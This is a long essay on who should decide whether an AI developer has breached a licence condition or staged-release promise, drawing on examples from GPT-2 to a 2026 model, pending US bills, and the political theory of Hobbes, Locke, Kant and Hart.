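# Who decides whether an AI developer has broken a licence condition or a staged-release promise

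## Conditional licences, staged releases and how a breach comes to be disputed

Developers of the most capable AI models often open a new model first to a small group, or with some abilities switched off, and widen access later. In a staged release, each step to a wider group depends on stated tests or safeguards. A conditional licence gives similar control to a public body, the licensing authority, which permits a developer to train or release a model and may suspend or withdraw that permission if the developer does not meet stated conditions.

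Under both a conditional licence and a staged release, a limit stays in force until a condition is met, such as the model passing a test. A developer that exceeds the limit before then commits a breach. If the developer admits the breach, only the consequences remain to be decided, but if it denies it, the limit is only as effective as someone's power to decide whether a breach occurred.

### Staged release from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

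The first prominent staged release was that of the language model GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). The company published only a much smaller version, out of concern that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. In May it published a model with 345 million parameters and shared two larger ones, including the full model, with partners working on AI and security. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) counts four sizes released over nine months, with research on possible harms between releases.

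According to Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, academics in language processing reacted largely negatively to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2's release. Some thought the model was nothing special and the secrecy was a bid for media attention. The release plan also contained almost no commitments that OpenAI could be held to. OpenAI listed what it had weighed before the May release, including how easily each size produced coherent text, how soon others might build the same thing and how much demand there was for beneficial uses, but it did not say what findings on any of these would have stopped the release. About the only commitment an outsider could check was to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

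*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) made an early proposal to bring in an outsider. It recommended that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly because auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. Choosing early users is a smaller job than ruling on whether the developer may move to the next stage, but it would take one decision away from the developer.

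How a developer gives access matters as well as how many people get it. While a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can cut a user off. Once people have downloaded the weights, the file of learned numbers that makes the model work, nobody can reliably recall the copies. Solaiman recounts that in 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted basis, and the weights leaked 12 days later. A developer can still restore the old limit after a dispute over hosted access, but probably not after one over a downloadable model, where punishment may be almost the only option left by the time anyone rules.

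The restricted releases of 2026 come with more documentation. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity level of its Preparedness Framework. This is OpenAI's safety framework, a published document in which a developer sets out which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In August OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It planned to make Astra available soon with safeguards against misuse, and to reserve advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers, with access through a programme called Daybreak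 Blue to follow.

OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were good enough. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It did not set a minimum refusal rate or name a test that Astra had to pass before Daybreak Blue members got access, so someone who thought 91.5% was too low could not have shown a breach. OpenAI also has a financial interest in the timing. Fortune (2026) reported that it regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream.

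### Four sources of obligation

Suppose OpenAI had opened Astra's full cyber features to every paying customer a week later. Whether anyone could have done more than complain depends on which of four possible sources the limit came from.

A staged-release commitment may be a one-sided public promise, such as a blog post that sets out the stages. Because the developer makes the promise to the general public, the law usually treats it as owed to nobody in particular. Consumer-protection or securities law may apply if the statement misled buyers or investors, but winning a deception claim does not by itself make the developer keep to the promised limit.

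A staged-release promise may be a contract term owed to the other party. A business customer or cloud supplier could bargain for a clause on who gets the model and when. That party could then sue if the developer broke the clause, or agree to drop it without asking anyone else. Restricted-access terms often protect the developer rather than bind it, since a developer that hosts the model keeps the right to revoke a user's access.

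A legislature may also require developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The developer still writes the framework, but it now owes compliance to the state, and a public official, commonly an attorney general, can bring a case. A cautious developer that writes a precise framework gives the official more specific commitments to enforce than a developer that writes a vague one.

Finally, the limit may be a licence condition, which the developer owes to the licensing authority. The authority writes or at least approves the wording. It may not need to sue, because it can suspend the licence and leave the developer to challenge the suspension. Members of the public who are harmed are not parties to the licence and have no claim under it unless a statute gives them one.

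### The argument over licensing

In September 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework for AI legislation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, its first pillar was a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* explained that the body would have had the power to audit companies seeking licences, and that private citizens would have gained a right to sue over harms. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy (2023), but the framework never became law.

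Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, argued for licensing because liability operates only after harm has occurred, and some harms from advanced AI could be too severe to wait for. Licences let a regulator set conditions before a company assembles the computing hardware, trains a model or deploys it. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Regulating only deployment would be too late for some dangers, since a rival state could steal a model from a badly secured cluster during training. Smith's conditions were security rules, testing of the model during training and before release, and monitoring afterwards.

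*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding rules, goes further. It proposes a training licence for models trained using more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), a compute licence for large data centres and an application licence for those who build on an approved model. The regulator could revoke licences, delete a developer's systems and pursue the developer criminally. One prohibition covers AI systems that gain access to outside networks, even with authorisation, where "the regulator deems the degree or scope unsafe by design". Under that wording, the regulator's own judgement largely determines whether a breach has occurred.

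There are two common objections. One is that licensing entrenches incumbents. Smith concedes the point in part, warning that sprawling burdens could lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies. A large firm can spread the cost of an application over far more revenue than a small one can. Drafters can soften this by exempting smaller firms, and some now do: Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes rules that would reach a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. (That draft would not create a licence, but the same threshold could sit in a licensing law.)

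The other objection is that licensing is unworkable. In one version, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that any rule which applies to models above a given amount of training computation becomes outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. In September of that year OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below that threshold. Even counting the operations is contentious. For example, if a training run fails and restarts from a checkpoint, it is unclear whether the repeated work counts twice. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the company, identifying it by its annual spending on research or computing.

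This seriously weakens the case for ControlAI's threshold, but it does much less to weaken the case for licensing, because an authority could license companies as easily as models. The worry about speed is harder to design around. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) favour a licensing and certification scheme, but they conclude that US agencies would need a new act of Congress to run one and that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. They look to the regulators of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors as models. But Smith notes that the science of testing AI is at an early stage, and that leading developers still discover new abilities and safety problems after deployment. If a licence condition applies "until the model passes the test", any uncertainty in the test also makes it uncertain whether the condition has been met.

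### What exists in December 2026

US law on frontier models is mostly state law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes statutes in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress has not passed a licensing regime. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the bills had reached the House floor. Democrats won both chambers in November, but in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

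Two of the federal proposals are full licensing schemes. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to obtain their right to operate from Congress, and smaller ones to obtain a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would need reapproval every ten years, and high-risk systems would need approval before release. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), the proposal is a framework that has not been introduced as a bill and does not yet define "AI company". The other proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that the bill remains in committee and would require developers of qualifying models to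 obtain government authorisation, which they could lose.

Most of the others leave a developer free to release unless the government steps in:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. It was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
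- The SAFE AI Act would combine mandatory safety frameworks with civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presented an outline on 19 November, with the bill's text still to come.
- Anthropic's private draft, the one that Baker Botts describes, would let the Department of Commerce halt a model only by asking a federal judge.
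- Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on audits and incident reports, belongs with these. One of the bill's two lead authors is still reworking it, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

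The difference matters in a dispute. While the authority is undecided, the model stays off the market if the developer needs permission to release it, but the developer can release it if the government has only a power to block.

### Three kinds of dispute

In a hypothetical case, a developer holds a licence to serve a model to 1,000 vetted users until the model passes a safety test. The developer opens access to 5,000 and says the model passed. The licensing authority says it did not.

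The parties may disagree about what happened, such as whether the developer ran the test on this version of the model, what the score was, or how many people were using the model on the day. Logs and test records can settle these facts if somebody outside the company gets to see them, but the records are not always clear. Users share passwords, for example, so 1,000 accounts may mean rather more than 1,000 people.

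The developer and the authority may also agree on every fact but disagree about what the words mean. Suppose the licence requires the model to "reliably refuse" dangerous requests, and both accept that it refused 94 out of 100. The developer calls that reliable and the authority doesn't. More testing won't help, because nobody disputes the number. The same kind of dispute can arise over "user" if one of the 1,000 turns out to be a company with 400 employees.

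The developer may instead stop arguing that the model passed the test and rely on an exception. Suppose the licence allows wider access in an emergency, for people defending computer systems against an attack in progress. The developer admits that it served 5,000 people and that the model had not passed, but says the extra 4,000 were defenders. The two sides then dispute whether there was an emergency and whether it required giving that many people access. Lawyers commonly expect the party that invokes an exception to prove that it applies.

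These questions need separating because they call for different expertise. An engineer with access to the logs can establish the score of 94, but has no special authority to say whether 94 is "reliable". A judge can interpret the word but may be unable to tell whether the test was run properly. A developer with a weak case on one question also has reason to shift the argument to another. All of this assumes that the developer cannot change the limit itself. If the company had only announced on its website that it would stop at 1,000, it could change the figure to 5,000 and continue.

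If neither side backs down, the dispute goes through six steps:

1. Wording. Someone writes the condition, ideally long before anyone has a reason to quarrel over it.
2. Facts. A finder of fact, the person or body that establishes what happened, determines how many users there were and how the model did on the test.
3. First ruling. An adjudicator, whose decision both sides must treat as settled at least for the time being, decides whether those facts amount to a breach.
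4. Interim position. While the developer contests the ruling, the 4,000 extra users either keep their access or lose it. A limit that applies during this period is an interim restriction, and if the case takes a year it may matter more than the final result.
5. Review. A court or tribunal examines the ruling. In judicial review it asks whether the official decision was lawful, often without deciding the facts afresh.
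6. Penalty. The developer pays a fine, or the authority suspends or withdraws the licence.

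## Who shall judge: the problem in political and legal theory

Much of the theory of who should judge a breach comes from older disputes about rulers and governments that held power on conditions. A king might hold his crown on condition that he kept the law, and a federal government might hold its powers on condition that it stayed within limits the states had set. These disputes were harder than a licence dispute, because the accused was often the strongest party in the country and the two sides recognised no court above them both.

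### The regress

The theoretical problem is a regress, in which every answer to "who judges?" raises the same question about the judge:

1. A condition constrains the holder of a grant only if someone can declare it broken.
2. That person or body is either a party to the grant or a third party.
3. If a party makes the declaration, the condition is only as strong as that party's will.
4. If a third party makes it, the third party holds its own authority on conditions, such as keeping to its remit and hearing both sides.
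5. Those further conditions constrain the third party only if someone can declare them broken, so the question returns.
6. Therefore the series of judges either goes on for ever or stops at one whom nobody can hold to any condition.

In the earlier example, a developer's licence allows 1,000 users until its model passes a safety test. If the developer decides whether the model passed, it can open access whenever it likes, but if the licensing authority decides, it can suspend a developer that met every requirement. A tribunal might have no stake in the outcome, but its legal powers are limited. If it used a dispute about user numbers to rewrite the developer's prices, someone else would have to rule that it had exceeded those powers. An appeal court could do that, but its powers are limited too.

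The third premise is too strong, because an obligation can have some force even when it is self-judging, meaning that one side alone decides whether it was broken. If a developer promises to stop at 1,000 users and then serves 5,000, it has to lie about the number or defend a reading of "1,000" that nobody will believe, and it may lose customers and staff either way. A developer that promised only "adequate" safeguards does not have this problem, so the premise is nearly true of vague conditions and less true of precise ones.

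Hobbes, Locke and Kant disagreed mainly about where the series stops, and about whether the last judge is under any condition at all.

### Hobbes, Locke and Kant

Thomas Hobbes held that the last judge has power unconditionally. In chapter 18 of *Leviathan* (1651), "Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution", he argues that a sovereign, the person or assembly with supreme power in a state, cannot break the terms on which it holds power because there are none. Subjects agree with one another to treat the sovereign's acts as their own, and the sovereign agrees to nothing. It could not have made a contract with the people as a whole, since they were not yet a single body that could be a party to one. Separate contracts with each subject would be void, because each subject has already authorised whatever the sovereign does, including any act the subject later complains of.

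Hobbes then supposes that there was a contract after all. One subject claims that the sovereign broke it, and another subject, or the sovereign, denies this. "There is in this case no judge to decide the controversy", he writes, so everyone goes back to protecting himself by his own strength, which is what people set up a state to avoid. This second argument does not depend on the first, so a reader who finds it absurd that subjects authorise their own mistreatment still has to say who would settle the disagreement.

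Hobbes also holds that the power to judge is useless without the power to enforce. The sovereign has the right to decide all controversies of law or fact, but if the sovereign gives away command of the armed forces, nobody will carry out the judgments. Hobbes blamed the English Civil War on the belief that these powers were divided between the King, the Lords and the Commons.

This is less of a problem for an ordinary licence, because a licensing authority is not a sovereign. Hobbes's sovereign may appoint judges, so a state can set a court over its own agency and require both the agency and the developer to obey it. Promises that the state itself makes are harder to enforce. Suppose a legislature enacts a law promising that any developer whose model passes a certain test will keep its licence for five years, then repeals the law after two. Unless a constitutional court or similar body can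 enforce the promise against the legislature, it lasts only as long as the legislature wants it to.

John Locke thought that an absolute ruler would not solve the problem of people judging their own cases. He accepted that people do this badly, since someone unjust enough to injure his brother will hardly be just enough to condemn himself for it, and that government is the proper remedy. But absolute monarchs are also men, and a monarch who decides his own quarrels with his subjects is doing what government was supposed to prevent. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), people belong to one civil society only if they have a common law and a common judge with authority to decide between them. An absolute prince and his subjects have no such judge, so toward each other they remain in the "state of nature", the condition of people without a shared government.

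Locke says the state of nature lacks three things: a settled and known law, "a known and indifferent judge" and the power to carry out a sentence. A licence likewise needs a clear condition, an adjudicator with no stake in the result and a penalty that the developer cannot ignore.

Locke says that when the dispute is over whether a ruler has betrayed his trust, "The people shall be judge". He reasons from ordinary delegation, where whoever appoints a deputy must be able to judge whether the deputy has done the job, and to discard him if he hasn't. Locke therefore considers the body of the people the proper umpire where the law is silent or doubtful and the matter is important. If the ruler refuses to accept their verdict, the only appeal left is "to heaven", by which Locke means force, and each person must decide for himself whether he is justified in using it.

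Critics said that this would encourage constant rebellion. Locke replied that people would rather suffer than resist, and that they do not act until the harm is widespread. That is a fair answer to the charge of disorder, but it also means that the people are no use as a judge of small breaches, such as 4,000 users above a release limit. Hobbes's question also remains, because "the people" do not sit as a court, and half of them may think the ruler kept his trust. Elections give them a procedure, but voters can use it only every few years, and they must judge everything a government has done with a single vote.

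Locke's point that whoever appoints a deputy can judge and dismiss him is more useful here than his point about revolution. A legislature that creates a licensing authority can change the authority's powers or abolish it. A developer that appoints its own auditor can likewise judge and dismiss that auditor, which is a good reason to have someone else make the appointment.

Immanuel Kant came close to stating the regress. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), he argues that every member of a state may use the law to coerce any other except the head of state. If someone could coerce the head of state, he would not be the head, and "the hierarchy of subordination would ascend infinitely". Later in the essay, Kant considers a dispute between a people and their ruler over whether he is governing properly. Neither side may judge its own case, so they would need another head above the head of state,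 which he regards as a contradiction. Arntzen's *Kant on Duty to Oneself and Resistance to Political Authority* describes this argument as conceptual. On this reading, civil society means life under a supreme power that no other authority can coerce, so a legal right to resist that power makes no sense.

Kant nevertheless holds, unlike Hobbes, that a ruler can do wrong. For him, a law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it, such as a law that makes one class of subjects a hereditary ruling class. But this test guides the legislator's judgment, not the subject's. If all subjects are taxed in proportion for a war they think unnecessary, they may not refuse, since the war might be unavoidable. They may protest if the government taxes some landowners and spares others of the same class. Kant therefore puts the ruler under a real obligation, but only the ruler may apply it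 with legal effect.

Kant's reason for exempting the head of state doesn't apply to an AI developer, even though a developer's safety framework can look similar. He exempts the head of state because nobody can stand above the highest authority, but a company has a state above it. Even for rulers, his position may be less absolute than it first appears. Guyer (2012) points out that Kant, unlike Hobbes, divides authority between a legislature, an executive and a judiciary, so a people represented by a parliament has genuine rights against the executive. Beck, in *Kant and the Right of Revolution*, quotes a note in which Kant objects to force that does not rest on a judgment with the validity of law. If that is his objection, a constitution could partly meet it by naming a body to give the judgment.

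Jean-Jacques Rousseau tried to avoid the need for a separate ruler to judge disputes. *An Introduction to Kant's Political Philosophy, via Rousseau* quotes his worry that if individuals kept some of their rights, there would be "no common superior to decide between them and the public". He proposed that everyone surrender authority to a body made up of everyone. But that makes the public the judge of its own disputes with its members, which most lawyers would consider a fault in any smaller body.

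### Judging one's own cause

The legal maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa* holds that no one should be judge in his own case. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, finds a classic statement of it in the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian. In the leading English precedent, *Dr. Bonham's Case* of 1610, a chartered college of physicians claimed the power to fine or imprison people who practised medicine without its licence. Chief Justice Edward Coke objected that the college's censors were acting as "judges, ministers, and parties". The college apparently also kept part of the fines.

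There are two common reasons for the maxim, and Vermeule quotes Hobbes for both. One is accuracy: people act for their own benefit, so a party who judges is likely to judge wrongly. The other is fairness, since if one party may judge, the other has an equal claim to do so. (Hobbes had no quarrel with the maxim between subjects. He just thought that it could not apply to the sovereign.)

The problem remains even when people judge their own case in good faith. Take Care's *Trump's Innocence and the Rule of Law* considers the possibility that President Trump sincerely believed himself innocent when he dismissed James Comey, the FBI director. Trump might have been deluding himself, and even if he was right, he could hardly persuade people who did not already believe him once he had chosen to shut down the investigation. Similarly, OpenAI may well have been correct when it ruled that GPT-6 Astra's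 safeguards were good enough, but its word gave sceptics little reason to change their minds.

Vermeule argues that the maxim that no one should judge their own cause is a misleading half-truth. Impartiality is one value among several, and public law often gives it up. In many places legislators set their own salaries and draw the boundaries of their own districts. Federal judges in the United States decide cases about judges' pay. Many agencies make rules, prosecute people for breaking them and decide the cases. So he thinks critics must do more than object that an institution would judge its own cause. They must also show that an alternative exists and would be better overall.

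Sometimes no impartial judge is available. In 1816 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether it could overturn state courts' rulings on federal law. Opponents feared that federal judges would judge the limits of their own power. Justice Joseph Story replied that the right of final decision "must rest somewhere" and that whoever holds it may abuse it. If the federal courts did not have the last word on their own jurisdiction, the state courts would have it on theirs. Vermeule finds the same argument in the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who notes that someone's decision must be final unless appeals go on forever, and that whoever makes it also rules on whether their own view is acceptable. Letting several bodies each interpret the constitution for themselves does not help, because each would still be judging its own power.

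In other cases an impartial judge is available but costs too much. Vermeule names four costs:

- The direct expense of appointing and paying one.
- Expertise, since the people who know most about a subject often have a stake in it.
- Independence, since a legislature that cannot judge its own members' qualifications is at the mercy of whoever can.
- Speed and motivation, which he calls "energy". Alexander Hamilton defended the president's power to pardon traitors on the ground that a well-timed offer might end a rebellion, while the chance could pass before a legislature met.

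A designer who accepts a self-interested judge for one of these reasons can still add other protections. The Philadelphia Convention of 1787, which drafted the US Constitution, let each house of Congress expel its own members. James Madison worried that a majority faction would use this power against its opponents, and the delegates agreed to require a two-thirds vote. This made abuse harder, though each house remained judge in its own cause.

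All four drawbacks arise with AI. A developer usually knows its own model best and can withdraw it in an hour, while a tribunal may need weeks just to understand the evidence. But arguments from the developer's expertise have to be weighed against its temptation to rule in its own favour. *Contra Nemo Iudex* gives developers only limited support, because Story's argument applies at the top of a legal system, where by definition there is nobody left to ask. Below the top there is nearly always somebody. A country needs some court with the final say on that court's own jurisdiction, but it does not need to let a company decide whether the company's own model passed a test.

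A developer that interprets a test result in its own favour may also gain months of revenue, whereas a judge who interprets her own jurisdiction broadly gains a little influence. Most of Vermeule's self-judging bodies answer to voters, to the politicians who appoint them or to rival institutions that want to limit their power. A developer answers mainly to customers and investors, many of whom want the release to go ahead.

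### The American compact

Story assumes that the two sides already belong to one legal system, but in the early United States that was part of the dispute.

In 1798 Congress made it a crime to publish false and malicious writing against the federal government. The legislatures of Virginia and Kentucky protested that the Constitution gave Congress no such power. Thomas Jefferson, who drafted Kentucky's resolutions, treated the Constitution as a compact between the states and wrote that when such parties have no common judge, "each party has an equal right to judge for itself". He argued that if the federal government were the final judge of its own powers, its discretion, and not the Constitution, would determine their extent.

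Other states answered that the courts were the proper judges. Madison replied in his *Report of 1800* for the Virginia legislature that the judiciary might itself exceed its powers or approve another branch's excesses. He accepted that the courts decide in the last resort, but only in relation to the other branches of the federal government. He argued that the states had created the courts along with the rest of that government, so the courts could not have the last word against the states as parties to the compact. His reasoning closely resembles Locke's argument that whoever appoints a deputy is the judge of that deputy's conduct.

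Madison had left open whether "the parties" meant the states together or each state separately. John C. Calhoun, the vice president from South Carolina, took it to mean each state. In his *Fort Hill Address* (1831) he argued that a single state could block a federal law within its borders if it judged the law unconstitutional. The other states could override it by amending the Constitution, which requires the approval of three-quarters of the states. Calhoun's scheme tried to stop the regress by naming a final judge and giving it a voting rule. It also gave the accusing state a large advantage, because the law would stay blocked there until three-quarters of the states voted to override it.

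Daniel Webster, a senator from Massachusetts, had already attacked this kind of view in his *Second Reply to Hayne* (1830). He argued that if each of the 24 states could interpret the Constitution for itself, a federal law might be valid in one state and void in another. In his view, the states did have a common judge, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme and extends the power of the federal courts to all cases that arise under it. Calhoun's side had the obvious reply that the federal courts are part of the federal government, so Webster had made one party to the dispute its judge.

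Madison rejected the single-state veto. In an 1830 letter to Edward Everett, he wrote that the Supreme Court was the ordinary judge of the boundary between federal and state power, and that impeachment, elections and constitutional amendment were available if it failed. If those failed too, the only recourse left was the right of revolution, which he considered a right outside the Constitution.

In 1832 South Carolina declared two federal tariffs void. Congress authorised the use of force but also lowered the tariffs, and South Carolina then withdrew its declaration and declared the force law void. The crisis ended without either side conceding that the other had been entitled to judge. Southern states used the compact theory again to justify secession in 1860 and 1861, and the war that followed decided the matter by force, as Hobbes would have expected where the parties accept no common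 judge.

Both sides had intelligent lawyers and a text they could use, and each could say that the other side's judge was partisan. I think most readers would now agree that Webster had the better practical argument, because a rule with 24 final interpreters is hardly a common rule. But he could rely on the Constitution, which named a court. The case for each party judging for itself is much stronger when an agreement names no judge.

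### Treaties, and agreements on AI

Locke noticed that the rulers of independent countries are in a state of nature toward one another, and that no agreement between them ends this except one to form a single political community. States still make treaties and accuse each other of breaking them, and no court has automatic jurisdiction over most of these accusations.

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), if one party to a two-party treaty commits a "material breach", the other may invoke the breach as a ground for ending or suspending the treaty. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without justification or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The rules are stricter for treaties with more than two parties. The other parties may act together by unanimous agreement, but a state may act alone only in limited cases,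 such as when the breach specially affects it.

Articles 65 and 66 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties cover what happens when a state denies that it broke a treaty. The accuser must give notice of its claim and normally wait at least three months. If the accused objects, the two must seek a settlement by whatever peaceful means they choose. If they haven't reached one after twelve months, either can start conciliation through the UN Secretary-General, but the conciliators' report is not binding. Under these articles, only disputes about peremptory norms can go to the International Court of Justice without a further agreement. Peremptory norms are the few rules, such as the ban on genocide, that no treaty may override. For most alleged breaches, then, the Convention slows the accuser down and requires it to give reasons, but leaves the final judgment with the parties.

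States can do better by naming a judge in the treaty itself. A state that alleges a breach cannot then escape the judge by declaring that the treaty no longer applies. In the early 1970s, India argued that Pakistan had broken two aviation treaties, that India had therefore suspended them, and that the council which settled disputes under them no longer had jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1972, because otherwise any party could disable a disputes clause by alleging a breach. For the same reason, the clause that names the arbiter in a licence or contract has to survive an alleged breach.

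Arms control shows what happens without such a clause. In 1983 the United States discovered a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, and this one was far inland. Both countries agreed that the radar existed, but the Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The two countries had a joint commission for such questions, but it could only discuss them. The dispute lasted until 1989, when the Soviet government admitted that the radar was a violation.

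Fred Iklé, an American strategist, had warned about a later stage of the same problem in *After Detection—What?* (1961). Arms-control planners were then preoccupied with inspection and seismology. Iklé argued that detection deters a state from cheating only if that state expects an effective response. There may be little response, because the injured state may have ambiguous evidence, face a public that wants to keep the agreement, and be reluctant to pay for new weapons.

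European history supports him. In March 1935 Germany announced that it was rearming in defiance of the Treaty of Versailles. Nobody disputed the facts or what the treaty meant. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35% the size of its own. An adjudicator would have added nothing, because no government was willing to act on the finding.

Proposals for AI agreements between states have tended to be more detailed about detecting violations than about declaring them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) is fairly clear about who would declare them. An international organisation would certify jurisdictions, not individual companies, if their regulation met agreed standards, and other states would restrict trade with uncertified ones. The organisation would judge the state, and the state's own regulator would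 still judge developers. A 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that limits the scale of training. It relies on tracking AI chips and verifying how they are used. Good tracking could show how much computation a state used, but the parties could still disagree about whether a project counted as prohibited research. If one of the two leading powers were accused, the effect of any ruling against it would depend heavily on its willingness to comply.

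Nuclear safeguards offer a more developed model. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency gather the facts, and its board of governors decides whether a state has failed to comply and reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto a response, including one directed at itself, so the regress of judges ends in a different place for them than for other states.

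### Hart's scorer

In chapter 7 of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart challenged the idea that the last judge can do as they please. He was replying to the view that the law is whatever the courts say it is, since nobody can overrule the highest court.

Hart imagines a game that people first play without an official scorer. The players apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree, but because they sometimes don't, they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. The players' statements about the score no longer have official effect, but the scoring rule has not changed. The scorer has a duty to apply it, and a player who says "that was a goal and he missed it" may be right, even though the goal will not count.

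Hart contrasts an ordinary game, in which the scorer's rulings are final but can be wrong, with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. In the second game, a player can't complain that the scorer made a mistake, because the scorer has nothing to get wrong. Hart argues that courts are normally like the scorer in an ordinary game, because their decisions are final but not infallible.

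This undermines the first and last steps of the regress. A condition can constrain someone even if nobody else can declare it broken, since the scorer can follow the rule because he accepts it. A judge whom nobody can overrule can also still be bound by conditions. If a tribunal makes the final decision that a model failed its test, the developer must keep to 1,000 users. Its engineers can still show that the tribunal misread the log, and their criticism makes sense because the condition was about the test, not the tribunal's opinion.

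The distinction also helps in reading draft laws. ControlAI's proposed ban on network access that the regulator deems unsafe would give the regulator something close to scorer's discretion. A developer could complain that the regulator acted in bad faith, but it would struggle to show that the regulator had made a mistake. If the condition instead capped the number of outside systems a model could reach, the final decision could be mistaken, whoever made it.

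Judges can also check one another without forming the single hierarchy in Kant's version. A court can overrule a licensing authority, a legislature can change the law that the court applies, and voters can replace the legislators. Each check works differently, and none of these bodies is above all the others in every respect. This arrangement does not need an infinite series of judges, though it offers no guarantee, since all the bodies might fail together.

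Hart's reply has limits, some of which he pointed out himself. Players tolerate occasional bad rulings. If the scorer makes them constantly, or stops trying to apply the rule, either the players stop accepting him or the game they are playing has become "scorer's discretion". The players' readiness to notice bad rulings is partly what keeps the final judge honest. This check resembles Locke's appeal to the people but is much milder, and it works less well if the players are a handful of developers who each benefit from a lenient scorer.

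Hart's distinction also doesn't settle who should be the scorer. A scorer who has bet on the match still gives final rulings under a rule he can misapply, but he is more likely to misapply it. The choice of scorer depends on the own-cause maxim and the disadvantages that Vermeule weighs against it. Hart's account has little application between states that never agreed on a scorer, as in the Krasnoyarsk dispute.

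Mistakes can also do much more harm than a wrongly disallowed goal does in a game. If a ruling wrongly allows a developer to publish its model's weights, the publication cannot be undone, even though the ruling was, on Hart's account, a mistake.

The largest limit comes from language. Earlier in the same chapter, Hart argues that general words have clear cases and doubtful ones. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it may or may not cover roller skates or a toy car. In doubtful cases the judge has to choose, so there is little difference between applying the rule and exercising discretion. A tribunal that reads "1,000 users" as 5,000 is wrong, but one that holds that 94 refusals out of 100 are "reliable" has made a choice that neither the developer nor the authority can prove mistaken. For a condition written mostly in such words, finality and scorer's discretion are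 nearly the same.

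## Wording a condition so that a breach can be judged

A drafter can leave the judge less discretion by making the condition precise. If the licence replaces "reliably refuse" with "refuse at least 95 of a fixed list of 100 requests", 94 refusals is a breach. But the precise wording doesn't help if nobody outside the company can find out how many requests the model refused.

### What the parties can see and what an outsider can check

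Economists who study contracts call a fact observable if both parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to an outsider, such as a court. Suppose a licensing authority sends an engineer to work in a developer's office. She and the developer's staff watch a model break into a series of practice networks, and a week later they watch it fail a formal hacking test that should have been easier. They all conclude that the test understates what the model can do. But nobody recorded the first session, so if the authority objects to the model's release and the developer claims that nothing remarkable happened, a tribunal has only their conflicting accounts to go on.

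If a condition depends on a fact like this, a tribunal can't usefully adjudicate it. The tribunal can still rule, because the law assigns the burden of proof. The developer wins if the authority must prove the breach, and loses if the developer must prove that it complied. But the result would be the same whether or not the developer had complied, so a developer that expects this gains nothing in court by complying.

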